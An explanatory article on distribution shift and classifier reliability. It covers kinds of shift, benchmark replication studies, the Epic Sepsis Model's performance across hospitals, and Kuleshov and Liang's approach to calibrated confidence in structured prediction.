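# Distribution shift and classifier reliability, with the work of Kuleshov and Liang

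## What a reported accuracy assumes, and how data can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained and tested a model and the data it receives in use. Much of the research on it concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one class from a fixed list, such as labeling a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Developers usually summarize a classifier's quality by its accuracy, the share of inputs it assigns to the right class. They measure accuracy on one collection of data, and the figure holds for similar data. If a hospital replaces its scanners, or a winter outbreak makes a rare disease common, accuracy can fall sharply without an error message or a visible change in the output.

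### What the test set measures

Developers usually start with labelled examples, each an input x with its correct class y, and split them into a training set and a test set. They adjust the classifier until its answers agree with the labels in the training set, then count its correct answers on the test set, which they kept out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The split is meant to catch memorisation, since a classifier that had merely stored its training examples would do well on those and badly on the test set.

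Applying a test-set accuracy to future use requires an assumption. In *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance*, Cieslak and Chawla (2007) state formally that every training and test example is drawn independently from one distribution Q(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of input and label. Most of the literature abbreviates this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. For the accuracy to hold in deployment, all later data must also come from Q. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats this as the default and gives the example of a cat detector that a company builds into a cat door, installs in a customer's home and never updates.

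If the assumption holds, test accuracy is an average over independent trials, and its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n) for accuracy a on n test examples. With 94% accuracy on 10,000 examples, that is about 0.24 percentage points. The formula accounts only for random variation in sampling the test examples, not for a change in Q. A test set ten times as large would shrink the standard error without making the accuracy figure any more relevant to a hospital with different patients.

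Cieslak and Chawla tested what happens when the assumption fails. They took nine datasets and four kinds of classifier, and biased the test data by deleting the quarter or half of the examples with the highest values on one feature. In some runs they also hid that feature from the classifier. The more heavily they biased the test data, the more clearly accuracy on it differed from accuracy on held-out validation data. In the most severe condition, with half the examples deleted and the feature hidden, the two accuracies differed for every classifier on every dataset, though only at 85% confidence rather than the customary 95%.

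### Two distributions and two demands

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a model trained on a distribution p0 and deployed on a possibly different distribution p*. Developers typically have plenty of labelled data from p0 and little or none from p*. Amodei and colleagues want a model that often performs well on p* and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

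A classifier can meet one of these demands and fail the other. If it gets half its new inputs wrong but marks those inputs as doubtful, it performs badly but still helps its operators limit the damage. Amodei and colleagues worried more about classifiers that are confident when they are wrong. Some of them had seen this in speech recognition, where a system trained on clean recordings did very poorly on noisy ones and was often highly confident in its errors. In medicine, a system could be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that it would not flag the case for human review.

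Detecting bad performance therefore depends heavily on the confidence score, the probability that a classifier attaches to its answer. *Calibrated Structured Prediction* (Kuleshov and Liang, 2015) calls such scores calibrated when they match true frequencies, so that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Those frequencies depend on the population, so a confidence score, like an accuracy, could be right under p0 and wrong under p*.

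### Which part of the distribution changed

If p* may differ from p0 in any way at all, nothing can be done. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the photographs stay exactly the same while every "cat" becomes a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat". No inspection of the photographs would reveal it. Researchers therefore assume that some part of the distribution stays put, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which part that is. They come from two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

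p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The first product describes drawing an input and then its label; the second, drawing a class and then an input from that class.

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs p(x) change and the label probabilities given the input, p(y|x), stay the same. A model built on younger patients meets older ones, but a given set of findings still means what it meant.
- **Label shift:** the class mix p(y) changes and the inputs within each class, p(x|y), stay the same. A disease becomes more common and its symptoms do not change.
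- **Concept shift:** p(y|x) itself changes. The same drink has different names in different parts of the United States. Doctors revised the criteria for sepsis, so a patient with the same readings could receive a different label.

Researchers have used the names for these shifts inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that some papers defined covariate shift as leaving p(y|x) unchanged, while another defined it as changing p(y|x). Their own definitions allowed covariate shift only where the inputs cause the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Many later definitions drop this causal condition, including those in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose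 models that still uses the same three kinds of shift.

It still helps to consider what caused a shift, because a difference in p(x) can have several causes that call for different repairs. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The input distributions differ, so investigators reweight the data as they would for covariate shift, but performance barely improves. They then find that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the instruments.

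We often cannot tell from unlabelled data which assumption is right, either. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, consider a pneumonia predictor whose only input is whether the patient has a cough. To use invented figures, suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough, that 5% of other patients do, and that 0.1% of patients had pneumonia when the developers collected their data. About 5.1% of patients then cough, and 1.6% of those who cough have pneumonia.

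In January the share of patients who cough rises to 8.75%. Under label shift, 80% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without it still cough, so prevalence must be 5%, and a patient with a cough now has pneumonia with probability 46%. Under covariate shift, that probability stays at 1.6%, and prevalence is about 0.16%. The same cough records thus give two prevalence estimates that differ by a factor of about thirty. A few hundred confirmed January diagnoses would decide between them, but operators tend to lack labels from p*. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes more generally, under its own assumptions, that data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

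The label shift assumption is easier to refute than the covariate shift assumption. If 90% of January's patients coughed, that would rule out label shift, because no mixture of a group in which 80% cough and a group in which 5% cough could produce that rate. Covariate shift is compatible with any rate of coughing. Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable. They consider its untestability more troubling for safety, because a system that relies on the assumption could fail silently.

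Covariate shift is also hard to define when the new inputs lie wholly outside the old ones. Suppose a classifier has learned cats and dogs from photographs and now receives cartoons. If p0 gives cartoons zero probability, then p0(y|x) has no definite value for a cartoon, and it is unclear what it means to say that it "stayed the same". *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes this objection to the usual measure of change in p(y|x) and proposes a replacement that remains well defined when the old and new inputs don't overlap. People reasonably supply the missing value for cartoons from their own sense of what a cat is, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

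Real shifts also need not fit the taxonomy. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change at once because they thought these were rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues hold that in healthcare such joint shifts are "more common than not". The later view seems more plausible for hospitals, since a new site can easily bring older patients, different scanners and different coding habits at once. The pure kinds of shift are better read as assumptions under which particular methods work than as a description of what usually happens.

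### New proportions, new make-up, new classes

People who say that the "composition" of the classes has changed may mean any of three things, and the consequences for accuracy are different.

Under label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. A classifier that gets 98% of class A and 60% of class B right keeps those two rates. Lipton and colleagues prove this from the fact that the classifier's answer depends on the class only through the input, so if the inputs within each class keep their distribution, the answers do too. Overall accuracy is then the average of 98% and 60%, weighted by the proportion of each class.

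| Class mix | Correct, from A | Correct, from B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 88.2% | 6.0% | 94.2% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 49.0% | 30.0% | 79.0% |
| 10% A, 90% B | 9.8% | 54.0% | 63.8% |

The model is the same in every row. A developer whose test set was 90% class A would report 94.2% accuracy in good faith, while a user with the opposite mix would see 63.8%. An answer of "A" is right 95.7% of the time when 90% of inputs are A, but only 21.4% of the time when 10% are, because most inputs that get the answer "A" are then misclassified members of B. A confidence of 95.7% on the answer "A" would therefore be calibrated in the first population and far too high in the second.

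This kind of mismatch can exist from the first day of use. Dive into Deep Learning mentions image classifiers whose developers collect 1,000 images for each of 1,000 categories, although no user's photographs are spread so evenly. Reporting accuracy for each class would remove much of the problem, because users who knew how common each class was in their own data could recompute the weighted average.

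That remedy fails when the make-up within a class changes, which is a form of subpopulation shift. Suppose the 60% accuracy on class B was an average over two equally common subtypes, one that the classifier gets right 90% of the time and another that it gets right 30% of the time. If the harder subtype grows to nine-tenths of class B, accuracy on B drops to 36%. Overall accuracy at the original 90/10 class mix falls only from 94.2% to 91.8%, a loss small enough to overlook, even though the classifier now mislabels almost two-thirds of class B. Monitoring the class mix would not detect this change because the mix stays the same.

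*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines the form of distribution shift in which the same groups appear in new proportions, and illustrates a related failure with photographs of birds. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training set appear against water and nearly all the landbirds against land, a classifier may learn to sort by background. It then misclassifies waterbirds on land, a group that was rare in training but may be common in use. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) studies a more severe form, in which the subtypes encountered in use were absent from training. For example, a model that learned the label "dog" from Poodles and Terriers must apply the same label to a Dalmatian.

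When a new class C appears, a classifier that must choose between A and B gets every member of C wrong. If C makes up a fifth of the inputs and the rest keep their 90/10 mix, accuracy cannot exceed 80%, and the example classifier would reach about 75%. The only useful response to an input from C is to decline to answer, which is called abstention. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that keep adjusting a model during use, calls this case "semantic shift" and notes that most of those methods assume it does not happen. Lipton and colleagues exclude it too, since their method requires training examples from every class that appears in use. COVID-19 is a real example. Butler and colleagues recount that it had no diagnosis code of its own in the ICD-10 classification until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory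 distress syndrome. A model trained on those records would have learned to classify COVID-19 as one of those existing diagnoses.

These changes all happen regardless of the classifier's weaknesses, whereas an attacker chooses inputs because the classifier gets them wrong. The two can look alike formally, and *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) groups adversarial inputs with corrupted and naturally occurring ones under covariate shift. But average accuracy offers little protection against an attacker. The example classifier fails on only 2% of class A, but an attacker who found those inputs could submit nothing else. Defending against an attacker is a separate problem from handling natural shift, and it requires considering the worst input the attacker can find, however rare that input is in ordinary use.

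## How far accuracy falls when the class mix or the inputs change

Published measurements of the drop in accuracy range from about 3 percentage points, on new photographs collected the same way as the originals, to 20 points or more, at a new hospital or in a new climate. Accuracy can fall because the new inputs, such as blurred photographs, are harder for any classifier, or because the classifier learned a rule that no longer works, such as recognising tumours partly by the colour of one laboratory's stain. Labelled examples from the new setting can correct an outdated rule, but they do little to make blurred photographs easier to classify.

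### New photographs, old recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand. Researchers had used both benchmarks for almost a decade and had compared so many models on the same test images that the best scores might partly have reflected tuning to those images. A new test set from the same source would show whether the scores held.

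For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two of them, both graduate students, did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original. The new test set had 2,000 pictures. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for images uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They showed grids of 48 candidates to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to select every image that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues picked ten images per class so that the selection frequencies followed the same distribution as in the original set, which gave a test set of 10,000.

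Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When an answer counted as right if the true class was among the model's top five guesses, that model fell from 96% to 90%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equated with about five years of progress in the field. A year before, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had reported losses of 4 to 10 points in an earlier version of the CIFAR-10 experiment, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*

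Chance cannot explain this, since with 10,000 images the sampling error is at most about one point either way at 95% confidence. The pattern of losses also does not fit well with a more plausible explanation, that the models had been tuned to the old test images. The later models had gone through the most rounds of tuning, so their scores should have been the most inflated and should have fallen the furthest. Instead, they fell slightly less than those of the early models, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which their experiment could not detect. They think it more likely that the new images came from a slightly different distribution, despite their efforts to avoid this.

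They had good evidence that small choices in collecting images could have such an effect. They assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, using different rules for which images to keep.

| Rule for keeping images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
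| Selected most often in the class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets by hand and removed wrongly labelled images. Accuracy still differed by 14 points between the top and bottom rows because some pictures were more obvious than others, and that gap is about as wide as the spread in accuracy among nearly all the neural networks they tested.

The matched images in the first row should have been slightly easier than the original ImageNet images, because workers in the same experiment selected the originals 71% of the time on average. Accuracy on the matched images still fell by almost 12 points.

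### Why the matched images were harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of that drop to noise in the selection frequencies. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of what share of people would select an image, and the errors do not cancel out when researchers use these estimates to choose images.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose every picture is either clear, in which case 80% of people would select it, or unclear, in which case 60% would. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images, so 80% of ImageNet is clear, compared with 20% of the unfiltered Flickr pool. If ten workers see each picture, the chance that exactly eight select it is about 30% for a clear picture and 12% for an unclear one. Among pictures with a count of eight, 91% of those from ImageNet are then clear, compared with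 only 38% of those from Flickr. A researcher who pairs pictures by their counts will think the two sets match, although the new set contains far more unclear pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues work out a smoother version of this argument. They let the true selection frequency s follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which leans towards lower values, in the Flickr pool. If n workers rate each image, the true selection frequencies in the matched set follow a mixture of the two:

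n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr(s)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set effectively consists of unfiltered Flickr images. Adding workers shrinks that share but never eliminates it.

To test the explanation on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues showed both test sets to new workers, 40 per image, all with good records. The workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the rebuilt ones 80.7% of the time, so the rebuilt set, which had seemed two points easier, was 4.5 points harder. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' data, using five workers per image instead of ten. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause.

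They then estimated how models would have scored on rebuilt images that truly matched the originals. Reweighting the images by the new selection frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. This estimate still contains some of the same bias, because even 40 workers give a noisy measurement. A standard statistical correction for the bias reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and modeling the noise explicitly reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. So about 8 of the original 11.7 points came from how the images were selected. Some of the remainder may have a similar origin, since the analysis ignored differences between strict and lenient workers. The rest could be a real shift or the effect of tuning.

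The correction by Engstrom and colleagues changes the explanation for the drop in accuracy, but the best model still classified only 72% of the rebuilt images correctly. That matters in practice, because people don't screen ordinary photos by asking ten others whether the subject is recognisable. The correction casts doubt on the idea that ImageNet models had learned something peculiar to the old test images. Most of the drop seems to come from the new test being harder. A follow-up by Recht and colleagues fits this reading, since training on part of the new test set did not explain the size of the drop either, but this is weak evidence because the new test set was tiny compared with the training set.

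The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain this way. Engstrom and colleagues did not study it. In a small trial by Recht and colleagues, people were about as accurate on the new pictures that were hardest for models as on the original ones, so those new pictures seem to have been harder only for the models.

### Separating a harder test from an outdated rule

A cleaner way to tell the two apart is to ask how well a classifier could do on the new data if it had trained on them. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, including Percy Liang, build much of their benchmark, *WILDS* (2020), around this comparison. It contains ten datasets with shifts from real applications.

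Write A(p → q) for the accuracy of a model trained on distribution p and tested on distribution q. Researchers usually report the raw drop, A(p0 → p0) − A(p0 → p*), which splits into two parts:

[A(p0 → p0) − A(p* → p*)] + [A(p* → p*) − A(p0 → p*)]

The left bracket measures how much harder the new data are, even for a model trained on them. The right bracket measures the accuracy lost by training on the original data instead of the new data. Koh and colleagues explain the difference with a model that finds wheat heads, the grain-bearing tips of the plants, in photographs of fields. The model is trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, its heads are harder to tell apart, and a model trained there would struggle too. The raw drop in accuracy would then overstate the loss caused by the shift.

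Few applications have enough labelled data from p* to train a full model on it. Koh and colleagues therefore train a second model on a mixture of old and new data, keep the training set about the same size, and test both models on the same new images. On the wheat task, the model trained partly on the new fields scored 63.3%, and the model trained only on the old fields scored 49.6%. Because both models were tested on the same images, image difficulty cannot explain the 13.7-point gap. If anything, the gap understates the effect of the shift, since the second model had to fit two kinds of field at once.

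### New subtypes within familiar classes

The BREEDS benchmark tests a model on subtypes that were missing from its training data, and it has another way of keeping difficulty roughly equal. Santurkar and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones such as "fruit", "bear" or "fence", so that each original class became a subtype. They then randomly assigned half the subtypes in each broad class to training and half to testing, so neither half should be harder on average. All the images also come from one dataset, which rules out differences in how people collected them.

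ImageNet takes its class hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings, which groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings" although they look nothing alike. It would be unfair to expect a model that had learned "covering" from umbrellas to apply it to a roof. Santurkar and colleagues therefore regrouped the classes by appearance before building four tasks, each with between 13 and 30 broad classes and between 4 and 20 subtypes per class.

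Models that did well on new images of the old subtypes lost more than 30% of their accuracy on the new subtypes in most cases. Human volunteers lost very little, and on two of the four tasks the difference between old and new subtypes was too small to distinguish from chance. Each volunteer saw example images from two broad classes, without the class names, and sorted further images into the two groups. Leaving out the names made it harder for them to rely on prior knowledge, but could not prevent it entirely. When the best network did the same two-way sorting, it clearly beat the volunteers on old subtypes but did worse on new ones.

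The human results indicate that the new images were not intrinsically harder, so the models must have learned rules that fitted the old subtypes too closely. The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture into numerical features, and the last layer uses those features to assign the picture to a class. To find where in the network the problem lay, Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer on the new subtypes. Accuracy rose considerably but stayed below that of networks trained from scratch on the new subtypes. The features therefore still carried much of the information needed to separate the classes, but they also accounted for part of the drop in accuracy.

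BREEDS measures an extreme case, because every test image belongs to a subtype absent from the training data. In deployment, new subtypes will usually appear alongside old ones, so the average drop in accuracy will be smaller and easier to overlook.

### New hospitals, regions and seasons

The shifts in WILDS come from real uses of classifiers. For example, an ecologist trains a model on photographs from some wildlife cameras and then installs more cameras, or a company trains one on reviews by existing customers and then gains new customers. Koh and colleagues trained standard models on each task and measured how far their performance fell on the shifted data.

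| Task | New in the test | Measure | Comparison score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in tissue image | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Land use from satellite image | Years | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Wheat heads in field photo | Countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Animal species in photo | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Star rating from review | Reviewers | Accuracy for 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |

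In the tumour task, Camelyon17, a model is trained to detect tumour tissue in small square patches cut from microscope images of lymph nodes. The training patches come from some hospitals, and the test patches come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Half the patches in each set contain a tumour, so the class mix stays the same and random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at the new one, and the error rate more than quadrupled.

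Laboratories stain tissue to make cells visible, and earlier work on similar datasets found that differences in staining were the main source of variation between hospitals. That suggests the classifier's rule is outdated, but the table can't confirm it, because the 93.2% was measured on patches from the training hospitals and the new hospital's slides may be harder to read. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied across repeated training runs with the same method, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a developer could have obtained a noticeably better or worse model by luck and been unable to tell which from the training data.

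The land-use task, FMoW, does control for difficulty, because it allows two models to be compared on the same test images. A model assigns satellite images to 62 categories, such as "shopping mall" or "educational institution". It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 or later. Koh and colleagues score it by its accuracy in the world region where it does worst. A model that had also trained on some recent images scored 48.6%, while one trained only on old images scored 32.3%, so the gap of a few years lowered accuracy by about 16 points. The loss varied widely by region. Accuracy on later images was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, which had many fewer training images.

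The wildlife camera task comes closest to combining a change in class mix with a change in inputs. Each camera has its own lighting, angle and vegetation, and some species are common at one site and rare at another. Macro F1, the measure for this task, combines missed animals and false identifications for each species and then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. It fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on cameras not used in training. Macro F1 cannot show how much of the fall is due to the scenery and how much to the mix of species.

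For reviews, the 71.9% is an average over reviewers, while the 53.8% is the accuracy for a reviewer at about the 10th percentile. Accuracy would vary between reviewers even without a shift, so the 18-point gap does not measure the accuracy lost on new reviewers. Similarly, the model in the WILDS task on toxic online comments is 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% accurate on the worst group, which Koh and colleagues define by the comment's label and the demographic identity it mentions. This gap exists before any shift occurs, but it shows how far accuracy could fall if that group came to dominate the comments.

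Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops in accuracy for WILDS, so its results don't show how far accuracy falls under a typical shift. They also examined several real shifts that barely affected accuracy and left them out of the benchmark. These included recognising objects from a car in new locations, and judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews from other years and product categories. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton likewise observe that data shift constantly in practice and that many of the changes are harmless. They also note that operators without labels for the new data cannot directly measure whether a shift is harmless.

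Accuracy fell by a similar amount in a weather-forecasting task from industry that used a different kind of model. *Shifts*, by Malinin, Band and colleagues, uses ten million records from the forecasting service of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Each record contains 123 meteorological measurements and forecasts, from which the model must predict the type of precipitation. The model is a collection of decision trees, whereas most of the models above are neural networks for images. It was trained on records from September to early April in tropical, dry and mild climates. On other records from those months and climates, its accuracy was 66.7%. On records from May to July in snowy and polar climates, its accuracy was 44.5%. Combining ten such models raised accuracy by about two percentage points in both settings, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

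The class mix shifted here as well. Always predicting the most common type of precipitation would have been correct for 37.9% of the familiar records and 30.0% of the new ones. The model's advantage over that baseline fell by roughly half, from about 29 points to about 15. Because season and climate changed together, we can't tell which contributed more to the drop. Malinin and colleagues also had no model trained on polar summers, so part of the drop may mean that precipitation in those conditions is harder to predict.

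All these image, text and weather results date from 2021 or earlier. The models in WILDS, such as ResNet for images and DistilBERT for text, were standard for their time but are small compared with current ones. Their scores show how far a classifier's accuracy can fall when its developers do everything else correctly, but they are not estimates of the drop for a model released in 2026.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

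One of the best-documented failures comes from a product in use, the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records software, offers hospitals the model to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis from the record and alert staff when the risk passes a threshold. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

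Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's documentation and other data it had reported gave AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63, which means the model put 37% of such pairs in the wrong order, compared with the 17% to 24% implied by Epic's figures.

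At the hospital's chosen alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases and raised no alert for 83% of the other hospitalisations. Those rates imply about 1,700 missed cases among the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis and 6,100 false alarms among the roughly 35,900 without it. Only 12% of alerts were correct.

A different class mix cannot explain the low AUC. The measure compares patients with sepsis to patients without it, and the relative size of the two groups does not affect it. If Michigan had differed from Epic's development hospitals only in its share of sepsis cases, the AUC would have been the same. The patients, the records or the labels must have differed in some way.

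Epic and the University of Michigan team certainly used different labels. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors did not dispute Epic's own analysis. He said that his team and Epic defined sepsis and its time of onset differently, and that Epic's reliance on billing codes was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Part of the gap may therefore be concept shift, since a model that predicts billing codes well can be poor at predicting what doctors need to know. Both accuracy figures could be correct under their own definitions of sepsis, but hospitals had bought the model to predict sepsis as Michigan defined it.

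Later research found that the model also did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. More sepsis on its own should have raised the share of alerts that were correct. The model probably did worse because seriously ill patients without sepsis can look much like patients with it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across other hospitals, so a hospital could not have predicted its own result from a single accuracy figure.

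Epic released a second version in November 2022 that addresses two of these problems. The first version applied the same fixed formula everywhere. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second as a set of decision trees trained on local data, with sepsis labeled according to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Local training narrows the gap between p0 and p*, at least until the hospital's patients or practices change, and the new definition brings the training labels closer to how sepsis is defined in clinical practice.

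The second version seems to rank patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These hospitals are different from Wong's, so the AUCs aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.63, but even the lowest is near the top of the range that Epic claimed for the first version.

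The same study still found that few alerts were correct, that the burden of alerts was high and that performance varied widely between institutions. When a condition is rare, most alerts can be false even if the model has a good AUC. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients in a hospital where 5% of patients have sepsis. For every 1,000 patients, it will raise 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

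## Kuleshov and Liang's case for calibrated confidence

The Epic Sepsis Model's alerts would have been easier to use if each had come with a probability that doctors could trust. Staff could then have hurried to a patient with a 60% risk and taken longer to reach one with a 5% risk, even if most alerts were false. Kuleshov and Liang wanted such probabilities for programs that read handwriting, label photographs or make diagnoses. Their method leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second, much simpler model to estimate how often the first one is right.

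### Too many outputs to check one by one

Calibrating a yes-or-no classifier is fairly simple. Developers collect new labelled examples, group them by the classifier's score, count how often the correct answer in each group is "yes", and report that frequency instead of the score. With ten classes, they can do this once for each class.

This approach fails in structured prediction, where the output combines many labels. A program that reads an eight-letter handwritten word chooses among about 209 billion strings (26⁸). A program that assigns one of 21 labels to each of 100 regions in a photograph chooses among more than 10¹³² combinations. No dataset could contain enough examples of each output to count how often it is right, and users would not care about most of the possible outputs.

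Many structured models produce probabilities. One common type, the conditional random field, assigns a probability pθ(y|x) to every possible output y for an input x, where θ is the model's learned parameters. Developers can use it to find the most probable output, called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) output, or to compute the probability of each single label, called a marginal. But Kuleshov and Liang point out that these probabilities are just numbers that sum to 1, with no guarantee that labels given a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

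### Calibration, sharpness and squared loss

A forecaster, in this literature, is a function F that takes an input x and returns the probability that some event is true. Let y be 1 if the event is true and 0 if it is false. In this notation, perfect calibration means that for every probability p that F returns,

P(y = 1 | F(x) = p) = p

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The same problem affects current language models. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies their stated confidence, notes that a model can look well calibrated by reporting its average accuracy for every answer, although this doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong.

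A good forecaster must therefore also be sharp, meaning that it separates likely events from unlikely ones. Kuleshov and Liang use a standard decomposition from weather forecasting to measure both properties at once. It starts from the squared loss E[(y − F(x))²], the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Let T(x) = E[y | F(x)] be the true frequency of the event among all inputs that receive the same forecast as x. The gap then has two parts:

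y − F = (y − T) + (T − F)

Squaring the right-hand side produces a cross term, 2(y − T)(T − F). Among inputs with the same forecast, T − F is a constant and y − T averages zero, so the cross term disappears on average. This leaves

E[(y − F)²] = E[(y − T)²] + E[(T − F)²]

The variance of y also has two parts, the variation within groups of inputs that share a forecast and the variation between those groups, so Var[y] = E[(y − T)²] + Var[T]. Substituting for E[(y − T)²] gives the final form:

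E[(y − F)²] = Var[y] − Var[T] + E[(T − F)²]

The loss has three terms: uncertainty, which depends only on the data; sharpness, which lowers the loss; and calibration error.

Kuleshov and Liang illustrate this with three equally likely inputs, 0, 1 and 2. The event is never true for input 0, always true for input 1, and true with probability 0.5 for input 2. The uncertainty is 0.25 for any forecaster. The table shows their sharpness and calibration figures and adds the total loss.

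| Forecasts for inputs 0, 1, 2 | Sharpness | Calibration error | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.030 | 0.113 |
| 0, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The forecaster in the second row is miscalibrated but has the lowest loss of the three. Replacing its outputs of 0.2 with 0, 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.8 with 1 removes the calibration error and reduces the loss to 0.083, the minimum possible because the coin flip is unpredictable. The third forecaster is already calibrated, but relabelling its outputs cannot lower its loss because it returns the same number for inputs 1 and 2.

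A forecaster groups inputs and assigns a probability to each group. Its sharpness depends only on the grouping, so developers can improve calibration after training by correcting the probabilities, without losing sharpness, as long as they don't merge groups that have different true frequencies.

### Events of interest

Kuleshov and Liang avoid the problem of too many outputs by having the user specify a small set I(x) of events of interest for each input x. An event is a statement about the correct output. Formally, it is the set E of all outputs for which the statement is true.

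In Kuleshov and Liang's example, a program reads four handwritten letters as "land". The user might want to know the probability that the whole word is right and that each letter is right, which makes five events. The event "the first letter is l" is the set of all strings that begin with l. The forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to the whole word and 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 to the four letters. The events depend on the model's answer, so if it had read "lamb", the last two letter events would have been about m and b.

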